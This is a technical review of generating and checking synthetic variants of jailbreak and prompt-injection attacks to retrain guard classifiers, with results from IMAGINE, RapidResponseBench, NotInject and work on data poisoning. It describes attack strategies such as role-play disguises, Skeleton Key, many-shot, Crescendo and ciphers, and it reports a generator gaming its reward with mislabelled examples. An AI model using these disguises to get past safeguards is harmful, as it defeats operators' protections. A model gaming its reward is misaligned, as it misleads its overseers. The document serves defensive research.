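The requirement for 30 examples is an obstacle for a developer who has only one. Proliferation could supply the other 29, but the extracted operators would then reflect the generator's version of the attack, including any errors. Sangfor's security team collects its examples from customers, its own red-teaming exercises, research papers and security forums, which is slower but probably more accurate. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it cannot represent an attack that builds up over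 a conversation.

### Training a generator to find new disguises

All of these methods start from an observed strategy. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) instead describes IMAGINE, a system that aims to generate disguises nobody has used yet. It trains a series of generators and forces each to write differently from the ones before it.

The researchers began with 600 pairs, each with a plain harmful request and the same request hidden in an innocent-looking scenario. The pairs came from an existing red-teaming dataset, which they enlarged by having another model invent new scenarios for the same requests. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, to turn the plain version into the disguised one. Most of the training signal rewarded the model for reproducing the disguised version in the pair. A smaller part penalised output whose meaning was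 too close to that version, to discourage the model from copying scenarios it had seen.

The researchers measured closeness using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the distance between two embeddings roughly measures how different the texts are.

In the second stage, they trained six copies of this generator one after another. Each copy minimised

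L = 0.2 L_con + 0.6 L_topic + 0.2 L_dis.

The contrastive term, L_con, falls as the copy's outputs move away from those of all the earlier copies and closer to one another, so each copy's outputs come to occupy their own region of the embedding space. On its own, this term would also reward gibberish, which is far from everything else. L_dis prevents that by favouring outputs that are close to known harmful requests and far from harmless ones. L_topic penalises outputs that repeat the plain request, but the penalty stops once their similarity to it has fallen to a set level.

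If the first copy hides request A in a museum, the second might produce

[a radio quiz] + [HARMFUL REQUEST A]

and the third, which has to avoid both, might use an exchange of letters. The payload stays fixed and the disguise changes completely.

The researchers used the IMAGINE examples to train chat models to refuse, rather than to train a separate classifier, so their evidence applies to classifiers only indirectly. On Llama 3.1, training on 3,000 IMAGINE examples cut the success rate of GPTFuzzer, an automated attack, from 76% to 4%. After training on 3,000 simple rewrites instead, the rate was 82%. The success rate of TAP, another automated attack, fell from 36% to 0% with IMAGINE and to 30% with the rewrites. Since both datasets were the same size, the variety of the disguises seems to have made the difference.

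The results were much weaker for ReNeLLM, an attack that nests a request inside a task such as completing a table. IMAGINE cut its success rate on Llama 3.1 only from 100% to 78%, while three public safety datasets cut it to between 24% and 30%. This contradicts the paper's claim that IMAGINE did best on every model and attack. Adding IMAGINE data to those datasets worked better than either alone and reduced the success rate to between 10% and 14%. On Qwen2.5, the rate stayed above 80% even with the combined data. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests about 50 test prompts per attack, so small differences between methods mean little.

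IMAGINE also takes more compute than prompting an existing model. Each copy needs its own training run, and the contrastive term compares that copy's outputs with those of every earlier copy. Training k copies therefore takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or 15 for six copies and 45 for ten. Attack success kept falling as the researchers went from six copies to ten, but so slowly that they settled on six.

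A more basic problem is that a developer facing a new attack would struggle to find 600 pairs. Liu and colleagues used a dataset of known strategies, and a generator trained on it may never produce anything like the museum attack. IMAGINE is better suited to preparing a classifier before release than to patching it in a hurry.

### Rewarding a generator for the classifier's mistakes

A variant's distance from earlier examples does not indicate whether it is difficult for the classifier. Ilin and colleagues targeted difficulty directly. They used the errors of their 300-million-parameter guard in two different ways to train a 7-billion-parameter generator.

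The simpler method was to select difficult examples from the existing training data. They computed the guard's loss on every example; the loss is high when the guard gives the correct label a low probability. They discarded the 20% of examples with the highest loss, assuming that many were mislabeled. From the rest, they kept those with above-average loss and fine-tuned the generator on them. The generator then wrote 10,000 new examples, and they trained the guard on these.

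The other way used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and adjusts itself to score higher. The researchers asked the generator for a prompt x with an intended label y, harmful or harmless, and made the guard's loss the reward. In simplified form,

r(x, y) = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the guard gives to the intended label. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the others in the batch:

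Rᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the batch) / (standard deviation of the batch).

A prompt that confuses the guard more than its neighbours do gets a positive score, and the generator becomes more likely to write similar prompts.

The generator soon learned to exploit this reward by writing examples that didn't match the requested label. Suppose the developer asks for a harmless question about museums. If the generator writes one that confuses the guard, the guard might give "harmless" a probability of 0.4, for a reward of −log 0.4, or about 0.9. If the generator writes the museum attack instead, the guard might give "harmless" a probability of only 0.02, for a reward of −log 0.02, or about 3.9. The generator then gets more than four times the reward for an example that the guard classified correctly and that now has the wrong label. When the researchers read the generated text, they found both attacks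 labelled as harmless and harmless questions labelled as attacks. Training on these examples teaches the guard to let attacks through and to block harmless questions.

The guard's scores on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts, reflect this. The table gives F1 (from 0 to 1) and the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the guard separates harmful from harmless prompts across all thresholds.

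| Training of the guard | F1 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus 10,000 examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| The same, with the generator also rewarded for errors | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| The same, after another round of rewards | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator on difficult examples improved the separation, but the rewards did not improve it further and a further round made it worse. The fall in F1 in the second row is harder to interpret because F1 depends on the threshold, and resetting the threshold after training might have recovered some of the loss.

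The generator also tended to break down quickly into writing strings of punctuation and repetitive code comments when trained with reinforcement learning algorithms that restrain the model less than GRPO does. The researchers found that the guard needed at least three passes through its training data beforehand, or the generator would beat it with trivial examples.

Something other than the classifier therefore has to check the generator's output. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025), which trains an attacker against models that read both images and text, uses an independent safety model for this check. The attacker scores 1 if that model judges the target's answer to be unsafe and the attack has the required format, and 0 otherwise. It would score 0 for a mislabelled museum prompt. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which trains guards for AI agents, goes further by running the agent's proposed actions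 in a sandbox to see what they do. It keeps a library of attack strategies, and most new ones must produce verified new bypasses before being added.

Checks like these increase the work needed to produce each example. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, or 1,536 in all, before each time it trains. The target model has to answer every attack, and a classifier has to judge every answer. The attacker trains twice per round, so each round requires 3,072 attacks.

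Trained attackers also tend to lose variety, which is the problem the paper addresses. GRPO and similar algorithms reward an attack for outperforming the others in its group. If the museum disguise works slightly more often than the radio quiz, training makes the museum disguise more common, and the quiz may disappear even though it works nearly as well. This is a serious loss for a defender, because a classifier trained on the attacker's output would get thousands of examples of the same disguise.

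### Measuring fidelity and diversity

Useful variants must be faithful to the attack and different from one another, but increasing one quality tends to reduce the other. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) defines both qualities numerically in a study of how altered images help to train image classifiers.

Affinity measures how much an alteration disturbs a classifier that has never trained on altered data. Let m be that classifier, D a set of test examples, D′ the same set after the alteration, and A(m, D) the classifier's accuracy on D. Then

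affinity = A(m, D′) − A(m, D).

A value of zero means that the alteration does not change the classifier's accuracy, and a large negative value means that the altered examples are very unlike the data the classifier learned from. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) gives a version that divides the two accuracies instead of subtracting them.

Diversity is the final training loss on the altered data. More varied data is harder to fit, so its loss is higher.

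Suppose the developer has set aside 20 examples of the museum attack and 20 harmless prompts, and a classifier trained on a few other examples labels 36 of the 40 correctly. After a language model paraphrases all 40, the classifier labels 34 correctly, an affinity of −5 percentage points. After a combination of three operators, it labels 24 correctly, an affinity of −30 points. The survey's version of affinity is a ratio, which would be about 0.94 for the paraphrases and 0.67 for the combination.

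Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured affinity and diversity for 204 alterations on one image dataset and 223 on another. Neither measure alone predicted final accuracy. Among alterations with similar affinity, the more diverse ones generally helped more, and among those with similar diversity, the ones with higher affinity did. Some very unnatural alterations were useful. Rotating half the images by 45 degrees had an affinity below −15 points and still raised accuracy by more than two points, but turning every image upside down cut accuracy by almost half. *DivAug* (2021) found some trade-off between the two measures and suggested that the best results lie at some balance between them.

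Affinity is useful to a guard developer because it depends on the classifier. A Spanish translation of the museum attack has an affinity near zero if the classifier handles Spanish as well as English, so training on it probably helps little, even though it looks very different to a reader. Removing the museum guide from the attack changes only one phrase but might sharply reduce the classifier's accuracy.

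The measures transfer less well to text because a variant's label can become wrong. The researchers could assume that altered photographs kept their labels, but a text variant can lose its harmful request. When it does, the classifier appears to get it wrong, and the affinity falls. Wrong labels are also hard to fit, so the training loss rises and the data appears more diverse. A batch of mislabelled variants can therefore get the same scores as a batch of unusual and varied attacks, and only a check of the labels can tell them apart. The researchers warned that maximising training loss with no other constraint would produce alterations that erase all the information in an image. Five years later, Ilin's generator, which was rewarded for loss alone, had the equivalent problem in text.

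Another way to enforce fidelity is to compare variants with real data. *Fence* (2026), which describes small guards for particular applications, pairs the generator with a second model that classifies examples as synthetic or real. With only one observed example of an attack, though, the second model would have almost no real data for comparison.

### Near-duplicates and the generation budget

*BARRED* (2026), a paper on synthetic data for guards, notes that simple prompting of language models leads to mode collapse, where outputs cluster around typical responses. For example, if a generator produces 1,000 versions of the museum attack this way, a large share may feature the same friendly guide in the same Egyptian gallery.

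The dataset then looks much larger than it is. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 variants are nearly identical and the other 100 are all different. The 900 account for 90% of what the classifier sees in training. Ecologists have a measure for this kind of imbalance, which they use to count the effective number of species in a habitat. If wᵢ is the share of the data in group i, the effective number of groups is

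N = 1 / Σ wᵢ².

Here that is 1 / (0.9² + 100 × 0.001²), or about 1.2. Spreading the data equally over the same 101 groups would give 101.

Experiments on images show how much the number of distinct examples matters. Normally a training program alters an image afresh each time it uses it, so the classifier sees many versions. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues instead altered each image once and reused the result, the classifier saw only as many different images as the original data contained. Almost every alteration then gave worse results than none, and the few apparent gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Peng's team made a similar comparison with jailbreaks, padding smaller training sets to full size by repeating examples. Attacks succeeded about nine times as often after training on copies alone as after training on a full set of variants.

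Ilin's team generated a million queries, but using all of them did not always give the best results. On ToxicChat, the first 100,000 raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.44 to 0.67, but with the full million it fell to 0.56. The full million did give the highest F1 on two of the other three benchmarks. When the team kept only synthetic examples whose embeddings were close to those of real examples from ToxicChat, F1 on that benchmark rose from 0.55 to 0.77. Part of this gain probably came from fitting the data to the benchmark.

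Filtering for closeness to real attacks does not remove near-duplicates and may favour them, so a developer also has to compare the variants with one another and drop those that are too similar. Creating variety during generation also helps. *SingGuard-NSFA* used 74 open models as generators to reduce the influence of any one model's tendencies. Ilin's team had a model list many specific concepts, inserted these into sentence templates, and then changed the style.

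A developer can also drop some of the variants that the classifier already handles. Ming's system runs each new example past the current guard eight times and counts it as hard if the guard ever gets it wrong or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. It keeps all the hard examples and only some of the easy ones, which leaves 50% to 70% of the batch. For the role-play attack, training on 2,235 of the 4,000 examples gave an F1 of 98.4, compared with 98.5 for the whole batch. Training on only the hard examples gave 89.4, so the easy ones were still necessary.

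The developer with the museum attack might divide the 2,000 variants as follows. The numbers in the last column are invented, and a real developer would have to measure them.

| Method | Variants generated | Left after removing near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 100 | 10 |
| Paraphrase, translation and format | 300 | 90 |
| New payload, same strategy | 1,000 | 600 |
| Combined transformations | 600 | 400 |
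| Total | 2,000 | 1,100 |

Generation would take two and a half hours at the rate Sangfor reports, about 800 examples an hour. New payloads get the largest share because they separate the strategy from the topic. Word edits get a small share because nearly all of them are copies of the same prompt, although a classifier that handles misspellings poorly would need more. The developer can also generate in batches of 100 and switch to another method once most of a batch repeats existing examples.

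This budget doesn't include a trained generator. The last two methods would produce 1,000 disguised requests, each with a known plain version, which is more than the 600 pairs that IMAGINE started from. A developer could use them to train a generator after the urgent patch is out. But all 1,000 would come from the museum attack, so the generator may not produce variants that differ much from it.

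## Checking labels and adding harmless counterparts

Every variant of the museum attack starts out labelled as harmful because the original attack was harmful. Label preservation means that the source's label is still correct for a variant after the generator has rewritten it. The label becomes wrong for some variants, and the developer has to find them before training. Even with correct labels, a classifier may learn to block every prompt involving a museum guide if its training data includes museum guides only in attacks. To prevent that, the developer adds harmless prompts that resemble the attacks.

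### How a variant loses its label

The table shows four ways in which the generator can spoil a variant.

| What the generator does | What the variant contains | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | An apology | Harmless |
| Softens the request | [the model plays a museum guide] + [HARMLESS QUESTION] | Depends on the policy |
| Drops the strategy | [HARMFUL REQUEST A] | Harmful, but no longer an example of the attack |
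| Garbles an encoding | Text that nobody can decode | Depends on the policy |

Peng and colleagues report many unfaithful variants and print two of them. One was supposed to contain an encoded request for help breaking into a network. The text was correctly encoded, but it decoded to a muddled question about ensuring secure access. The other used Skeleton Key, a strategy in which the attacker tells the model to answer everything and attach a warning to sensitive content. The generator reproduced the strategy but paired it with a question about making a harmless emergency signal from household items. Both variants kept the attack strategy but lost the harmful request, probably because the generator's own safety training steered it away from that request.

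One of the variants presented as faithful was meant to ask about identity theft, but its requests concern self-harm. This fault is less serious because the label is still right, but if it happens often, the batch will contain too many examples of some harms and too few of others.

Whether a softened variant is mislabelled depends on what the developer wants to block. Sharma and colleagues instructed their classifiers to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the cipher hides, and any conversation too obfuscated to understand. Under that policy, a harmless question in a cipher is correctly labelled as harmful, and so is a garbled encoding. Ming's team at Sangfor instead labelled harmless requests in classical Chinese as harmless. Both choices are reasonable, because few honest users need to teach a chatbot a cipher, but many write in an old-fashioned style or ask for a role-play.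 The museum guide is an ordinary role-play, so a museum prompt with a harmless question should count as harmless.

It is unclear how much label errors matter. Peng's team trained on roughly as many attacks as they had tried to generate, so they seem to have kept nearly every variant, including any mislabeled ones. Their classifier still blocked most attacks. But they measured false positives only on WildChat, where most prompts look nothing like a jailbreak, so a classifier that had learned to block harmless role-plays could still have passed.

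Sharma's team generated attacks automatically and kept those that drew a harmful answer from the target system, but many of the answers did not address the original question. Training on these off-target attacks made the classifiers perform worse in automated tests, and the classifiers also blocked too many harmless prompts.

### Checking a batch

A developer can run the cheap checks first and save human attention for what is left:

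1. The developer removes refusals. A search for stock apologies finds the obvious ones, and a language model can look for the rest, as it did for Sharma's team.
2. The developer tests whether the strategy and the payload have survived, as two separate questions. A program decodes any encoding. A language model then states the request in plain words and compares it with the one that the generator was supposed to use.
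3. A judge model reads the whole variant alongside the policy and decides whether it is harmful.
4. People read a random sample of the variants that the judge accepted and another of those it rejected.
5. The developer removes duplicates. Doing this earlier could mean keeping the mislabelled copy from a pair and throwing away the sound one. If the judge has given opposite verdicts on two nearly identical variants, a person should look at both.

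Searching for the payload's exact words is a poor way to do the second check. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) had a similar problem labelling tool outputs after planting attacks in the emails, calendar entries and other data that software tools return to AI agents. A text search would have missed some of the attacks because the software changed the line breaks when it formatted the output. Liu instead ran each tool call with and without the attack and labelled the output as attacked if the two results differed.

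The judge also needs a precise question. After the trouble with off-target attacks, Sharma and colleagues compared each attack's answer with a reference answer instead of asking only whether it was harmful. They got the reference by putting the original question, in plain form, to a model that had not been trained to refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the two answers, and the researchers kept the attack only if the answers overlapped enough. This method requires a model that will answer dangerous questions and somewhere safe to store its answers. A developer who lacks either can still have a judge read the prompt alone, though it may be harder to tell whether a heavily disguised request still makes sense.

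In a related grading task, the same team had a language model rewrite disguised answers in plain English before grading them. They also had one step count the key points in an answer and a later step give the verdict. Separating these steps reduced the number of answers the system marked as harmful but human reviewers found harmless.

### How many errors remain

Suppose a developer has 1,000 variants, 15% of them mislabelled. The judge rejects 10% of the correctly labelled variants and accepts 20% of the mislabelled ones.

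| | Correctly labelled | Mislabelled | Total | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before judging | 850 | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Accepted | 765 | 30 | 795 | 3.8% |
| Rejected | 85 | 120 | 205 | 59% |

In general, if m is the share of variants that are mislabelled, a the share of sound variants that the judge rejects, and b the share of mislabelled variants that it accepts, then the share of errors among the accepted variants is

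e = mb / (mb + (1 − m)(1 − a)).

Reducing b from 20% to 10% would halve the remaining errors, from 3.8% to 1.9%. Reducing a from 10% to 5% would lower them only to 3.6%, but it would keep about 43 more sound variants.

A second judge with the same error rates would cut the 30 remaining errors to 6 if the two judges' errors were independent. Two language models trained on similar data probably misjudge many of the same variants, so the real number would be between 6 and 30. The second judge would also reject more valid variants.

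The 85 valid variants that the first judge rejected may be the most useful in the batch, because a judge is more likely to misread an unusual disguise than a plain one. If all 85 came from a group of 200 variants that each combine several transformations, the developer would lose more than 40% of that group, and the classifier would train mostly on attacks that are easy to recognise.

Human review can reveal both kinds of error. In a random sample of 100 accepted variants, a reviewer should find about four that are mislabelled. The chance of finding none is about 2%, so a clean sample would be good evidence that the judge accepts fewer mislabelled variants than assumed. The reviewer would also need to check rejected variants to discover that the judge is too strict, since about 21 in a sample of 50 would be sound.

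The developer can reuse some of the rejected variants as harmless counterparts. Many of the 120 mislabelled ones may consist of a museum guide and a harmless question, and the developer can relabel these once a person has confirmed that they are harmless.

### Why attacks need harmless counterparts

If the developer trains on the 795 accepted variants and 795 ordinary harmless prompts that never mention a museum, a classifier can make almost no mistakes on this data by blocking every museum prompt. Training then does little to make it use the request itself. If 200 of the harmless prompts also feature a museum guide, blocking every museum prompt produces 200 mistakes. To avoid them, the classifier has to learn what separates a harmful museum prompt from a harmless one.

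A counterpart can share the attack's strategy, its topic or its wording:

[the model plays a museum guide] + [HARMLESS QUESTION] + [the answer takes the form of an exhibit label]

[a general question about the subject of HARMFUL REQUEST A]

[an everyday sentence containing words that are common in attacks]

Counterparts of the first kind weaken the link between the strategy and the harmful label, which proliferation is meant to strengthen. This is appropriate for role-play, which has many innocent uses. But when a strategy has almost none, such as an instruction to ignore all safety rules, the developer may prefer to keep the link and block any prompt that uses the strategy.

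Peng's team matched their attacks with an equal number of harmless prompts, but took them from WildChat rather than writing them to resemble the attacks. Sharma and colleagues balanced their automatically generated attacks with a nearly equal number of harmless conversations about the same dangerous topics, such as questions about whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and harmless conversations usually made up less than 2% of the training data.

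The same team generated much of their harmless data from a "harmless constitution", a written list of permitted kinds of content. To measure how much this data contributes, they trained classifiers with and without it, and gave both versions the same fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the constitution data improved robustness against jailbreaks by over 40%.

Training on harmless examples also helps a classifier catch attacks. Sharma's team set the classifier's threshold based on how it scored harmless queries. Better training on harmless chemistry lowers the scores of harmless chemistry questions, so the developer can lower the threshold and block more attacks at the same false positive rate.

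They then divided the harmless data into three groups and removed one at a time. The groups were harmless chemistry, harmless material on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, which counted as harmless because the classifiers were supposed to detect only information about chemical weapons. Removing any group made the classifiers worse, especially the classifier that read the model's answers, and no single group mattered most for both. The fixed pool of ordinary text did not make up for the loss of any group.

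Harmless counterparts need the same checks as variants, because they can also resemble the attacks too closely. When Sharma's team built their later chemical-weapons classifiers, they left out the data from automated red teaming because its "benign" examples were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the labels less reliable.

### Over-defence from trigger words

A prompt injection is text that tries to override the instructions an AI system is following, often by telling it to ignore them. A detector trained on a few such attacks may treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack, even when a programmer is asking whether to ignore a warning. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) calls this over-defence and introduces a test for it named NotInject.

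The researchers compared how often words appear in attacks and in ordinary prompts. A language model and three human reviewers then narrowed the list to 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, 113 of each kind, 339 in all. They had the model check the sentences for accidental attacks and then reviewed them by hand.

The detectors available in 2024 did badly. PromptGuard caught 97.1% of attacks in other test sets but wrongly flagged 336 of the 339 harmless sentences. A developer who tested it only on attacks would have thought it excellent. LlamaGuard3, a general safety model, wrongly flagged only one harmless sentence but caught only 28.3% of attacks.

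Li and Liu then trained their own detector on about 76,000 examples and tried two additions to the data. One was 435 synthetic attacks in formats the data lacked, such as spreadsheets and log files. The other was 1,000 harmless sentences. To create them, Li and Liu ran the detector on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write the sentences using the flagged tokens, then trained the detector again from scratch.

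| Training data | NotInject sentences passed | Other harmless text passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
| Plus 435 synthetic attacks | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Plus 1,000 harmless sentences | 89.4% | 84.7% | 71.6% |
| Plus both | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

The synthetic attacks made up less than 1% of the data, yet the detector wrongly flagged 37 more NotInject sentences after training on them. But it passed more of the other harmless text, so a developer who tested only on ordinary prompts would have seen an improvement on every measure. Adding the harmless sentences more than reversed the rise in wrongly flagged NotInject sentences and kept the gain in attacks caught. Continuing to train the existing detector on the new sentences worked much less well than starting again, and the resulting detector passed only 68.1% of NotInject.

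New rules, like new training data, can make a detection system wrongly flag more harmless text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a system made of separate components. Adding one component for catching attacks raised the number of harmless NotInject sentences the system flagged from 3 to 13.

Newer guards do much better on NotInject, though some still flag sentences more often when they contain more trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that a guard called Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard went from none to 3.5%, or four sentences out of 113, and LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, flagged no sentences.

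### When the counterparts are too artificial

Some of Li and Liu's improvement probably came from the similarity between their training data and their test. GPT-4o-mini wrote both from the same kind of prompt, building sentences around one, two or three suspicious words. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) later published the detector under a new name, *PIGuard*, and other researchers have since tested it on different material.

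Liu ran PIGuard on 339 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, and it flagged 29.5% of them. An agent that stopped whenever PIGuard flagged something would fail about 60% of the tasks even with no attacker present. One flagged output, a message confirming a password change, contains no instruction and has little in common with the sentences in NotInject.

Shire and Kim (2026) tested this remedy in *PIDS-Bench* by training detectors with added harmless examples that resembled attacks. False positives nearly disappeared on stress-test prompts of the kind they had curated, but remained common on security-related prompts from public collections. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of the public prompts. Adding more of the same harmless examples did not fix this, and no threshold gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while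 flagging 10% or fewer of the public prompts. The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts, so false positive rates should be lower in normal traffic. They also did not try training on harmless examples from the same public collections, which might have worked better.

A developer should therefore take some counterparts from real traffic instead of having the generator write them all. Liu's results suggest that this may help but is not guaranteed to. Horizon-Labs, a detector whose training included agent-style data, flagged none of the AgentDojo outputs. Sheltron also trained on such data but flagged 10.6%, while a small version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none even though it had not trained on such data.

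### Protecting the training data

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can manipulate retraining through the examples they supply. Ordinary label checks give some protection, but they are designed to catch the generator's accidental mistakes, so a developer also has to plan for deliberate manipulation.

For each variant, the developer should record the observed example it came from, the account or person that supplied that example, the generator and the judge's verdict. If a source later proves untrustworthy, the developer can delete everything derived from it and retrain. Without the record, the developer may have to discard the whole batch.

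The record also lets developers limit each source's influence. Suppose that 50 observed examples yield 20 variants each, and one account supplied 40 of the examples, so 800 of the 1,000 variants come from that account. A cap of 100 variants per source would reduce its share of the batch from 80% to a third, since the other sources still contribute 200. One person may control several accounts, so the cap should apply to linked accounts together. When a developer has only one observed example, every variant comes from the same source, so the cap has to apply to the training set as a whole. A cap can't be the only defence, because Huang's team did serious damage by controlling just 1% of the training data.

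People should inspect the generated examples as well as the observed ones, because the classifier learns mostly from the generated ones. When Huang's team had a language model screen incoming examples, it missed about 10% of the manipulated ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Switching to a generator trained to resist manipulation removed the damage in the one case they tested, but they expect more determined attackers to get around it.

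Finally, the developer should test the retrained classifier on separate groups of harmless prompts before release, because an overall false positive rate can hide a serious problem. If role-plays about museums make up 0.1% of traffic and the classifier blocks all of them, the overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. In a milder case, classifiers built by Sharma's team increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on general traffic but blocked an additional 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat. They also flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% of those from GPQA, which are at graduate level.

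The groups should include each attack's strategy with harmless requests, its topic without the strategy, and the languages and formats the generator used. Each group needs enough prompts to reveal a problem. If the true false positive rate is 2%, a test with 150 prompts has about a 95% chance of catching at least one error, while a test with 20 has only a one-in-three chance. When the classifier fails on a group, the developer can add similar harmless examples and retrain. Sharma and colleagues reduced false positives this way in preliminary experiments. They identified topics that an earlier classifier had blocked too often and added them to the list of permitted content.

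## Retraining the classifier and what it gains

A developer can use a batch of checked variants and harmless counterparts in several ways, not all of which involve retraining. Peng and colleagues compared five in RapidResponseBench, the benchmark they published in 2024. Fine-tuning a guard blocked the most attacks and added the fewest refusals of harmless prompts. The other methods matter because some can take effect sooner, and because researchers have since developed one of them, retrieval, much further.

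### Five ways to use the variants

Fine-tuning trains an existing guard further on the new examples, which changes its weights. A guard fine-tuned on the museum attack can learn how the attack combines the role, the answer format and the request. The method needs a training run, which can make the guard worse at detecting things it used to catch.

A cheaper option is logistic regression on embeddings. A small ready-made model turns each prompt x into a list of numbers φ(x), and the developer fits a weight for each number:

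p(harmful | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·φ(x) + b))).

Fitting w and b to a few thousand prompts takes seconds. But the embedding model doesn't change, so the classifier can use only the distinctions the embeddings already contain. If harmful and harmless museum prompts have nearly the same embedding, no choice of weights will separate them.

With retrieval, the developer stores the attacks in a searchable collection and leaves the guard's weights unchanged. When a prompt arrives, the system finds the five most similar stored attacks and adds them to the guard's prompt as examples. Adding an attack to the collection takes moments. The method fails when the search returns the wrong examples, and it makes every call to the guard longer. In RapidResponseBench the collection held only attacks, so even an innocent question would have reached the guard alongside five attacks.

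A regular expression is a text pattern that a program can search for, such as "museum guide" followed at any distance by "exhibit label". Peng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a pattern for each attack and each variant. A program checked that the pattern matched the attack, matched none of a fixed set of harmless prompts and ran in a reasonable time. If a pattern failed, Claude received the reason and tried again, for up to five attempts. The finished system blocks any prompt that matches at least one pattern. It runs fast and a person can read the rules, but an attacker can evade the museum pattern by writing "gallery docent" instead of "museum guide". False positives also accumulate across patterns. If 6,000 patterns each wrongly match one harmless prompt in a million, together they could block up to 0.6% of harmless traffic.

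A defensive suffix is text that the system adds to the user's prompt, containing a reminder of the main model's principles and an instruction to consider the request carefully. Claude drafted the suffixes too. The researchers tested each draft on one attack, which the main model had to refuse, and one harmless prompt, which it had to answer. When a new prompt arrives, the system looks up the suffix written for a similar attack. The weakness is that the main model still decides whether to answer, and the attack has already worked on it once.

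Peng and colleagues give no deployment times, but all five methods used the same generated variants, and generating them may take longer than any later step. The patterns and suffixes also need thousands more calls to a language model, so they may not be ready any sooner than a fine-tuned guard. The lighter methods save the most time when the developer has only the confirmed attack and no variants. In that situation the suffix blocked more attacks than fine-tuning or regular expressions, so it is a reasonable stopgap for the first few hours.

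### The design of RapidResponseBench

The table shows the benchmark's six attack strategies and the unseen variant of each.

| Strategy | Form seen in training | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attack model rewrites the request until it works | Some words translated, misspelled or broken up |
| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside a table or script to complete | The request sits inside a paragraph to complete |
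| Skeleton Key | The user asks for answers with warnings in place of refusals | A further instruction about how to begin the answer |
| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of a model complying | More examples |
| Crescendo | A conversation moves gradually towards the request | The user's messages are encoded |
| Cipher | The request is in one of two codes | A different code |

The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Llama Guard 2, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard model, screened the prompts for all three. An attack succeeded if it got past the guard and produced a response that a separate judge model classified as harmful. The plain many-shot attack never got past Llama Guard 2, so the researchers altered it until it did. The altered version still never worked on GPT-4o, so they left that combination out.

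Some of the unseen variants are much closer to the original attacks than others. The many-shot variant is a longer version of the same attack, but a guard that has learned to spot one code may have learned nothing about spotting another. An average over all six variants therefore mixes easy and hard tests.

### Results with one example per strategy

Each method first received a single observed example of each strategy, plus the variants generated from it. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants, averaged over the three models. An attack that previously worked half the time would now work in 0.2% of attempts, and its unseen variant in 3.2%. An attacker would need about 31 attempts on average to succeed once with the variant, assuming independent attempts.

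The first figure is less precise than it looks. Each test had about 1,700 attempts, with 100 harmful requests per strategy on each model. Even if all of them had worked before the update, a 99.6% reduction would leave only about seven successes, and two or three more would change the reduction from 250-fold to roughly 170-fold. The figure for unseen variants is based on more successes and is more reliable.

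Regular expressions also did well on the original attacks, with more than a 15-fold reduction from one example. They lost much more of their advantage on the unseen variants, as expected of a method that matches wording, and so did logistic regression on embeddings. Retrieval lost less of its advantage, and the suffix sometimes did better on unseen variants than on the originals. Most methods improved with more observed examples, but fine-tuning achieved most of its gain with just one.

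All five methods increased refusals on WildChat, and fine-tuning increased them least. This result is hard to interpret because the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat. A guard could do well on both measures by learning to tell WildChat prompts from machine-written attacks, without learning much about any attack strategy. Peng and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, so some of the benefit may have come from fitting it to that collection.

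The researchers also chose each test attack variant in advance, while an adaptive attacker would try many alterations against the updated guard and keep whichever worked. Developers have also replaced all three target models and the guard since 2024.

### A test on live traffic

The closest thing to independent confirmation comes from Sangfor, where Ming and colleagues retrained a 1.7-billion-parameter guard six times between April and June 2026. They drew their tests from customers' traffic, and Sangfor's security team added a few harmless prompts where the traffic had too few. The harmless prompts in these tests use the same disguises or topics as the attacks, so a guard can't pass by recognising where a prompt came from.

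Before retraining, the guard caught 97.4% of harmful role-plays but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 97.7% of harmful role-plays and blocked 1.7% of harmless ones. Almost all of the improvement came from harmless prompts that the guard now let through, so a benchmark that measured only attack success would have missed it.

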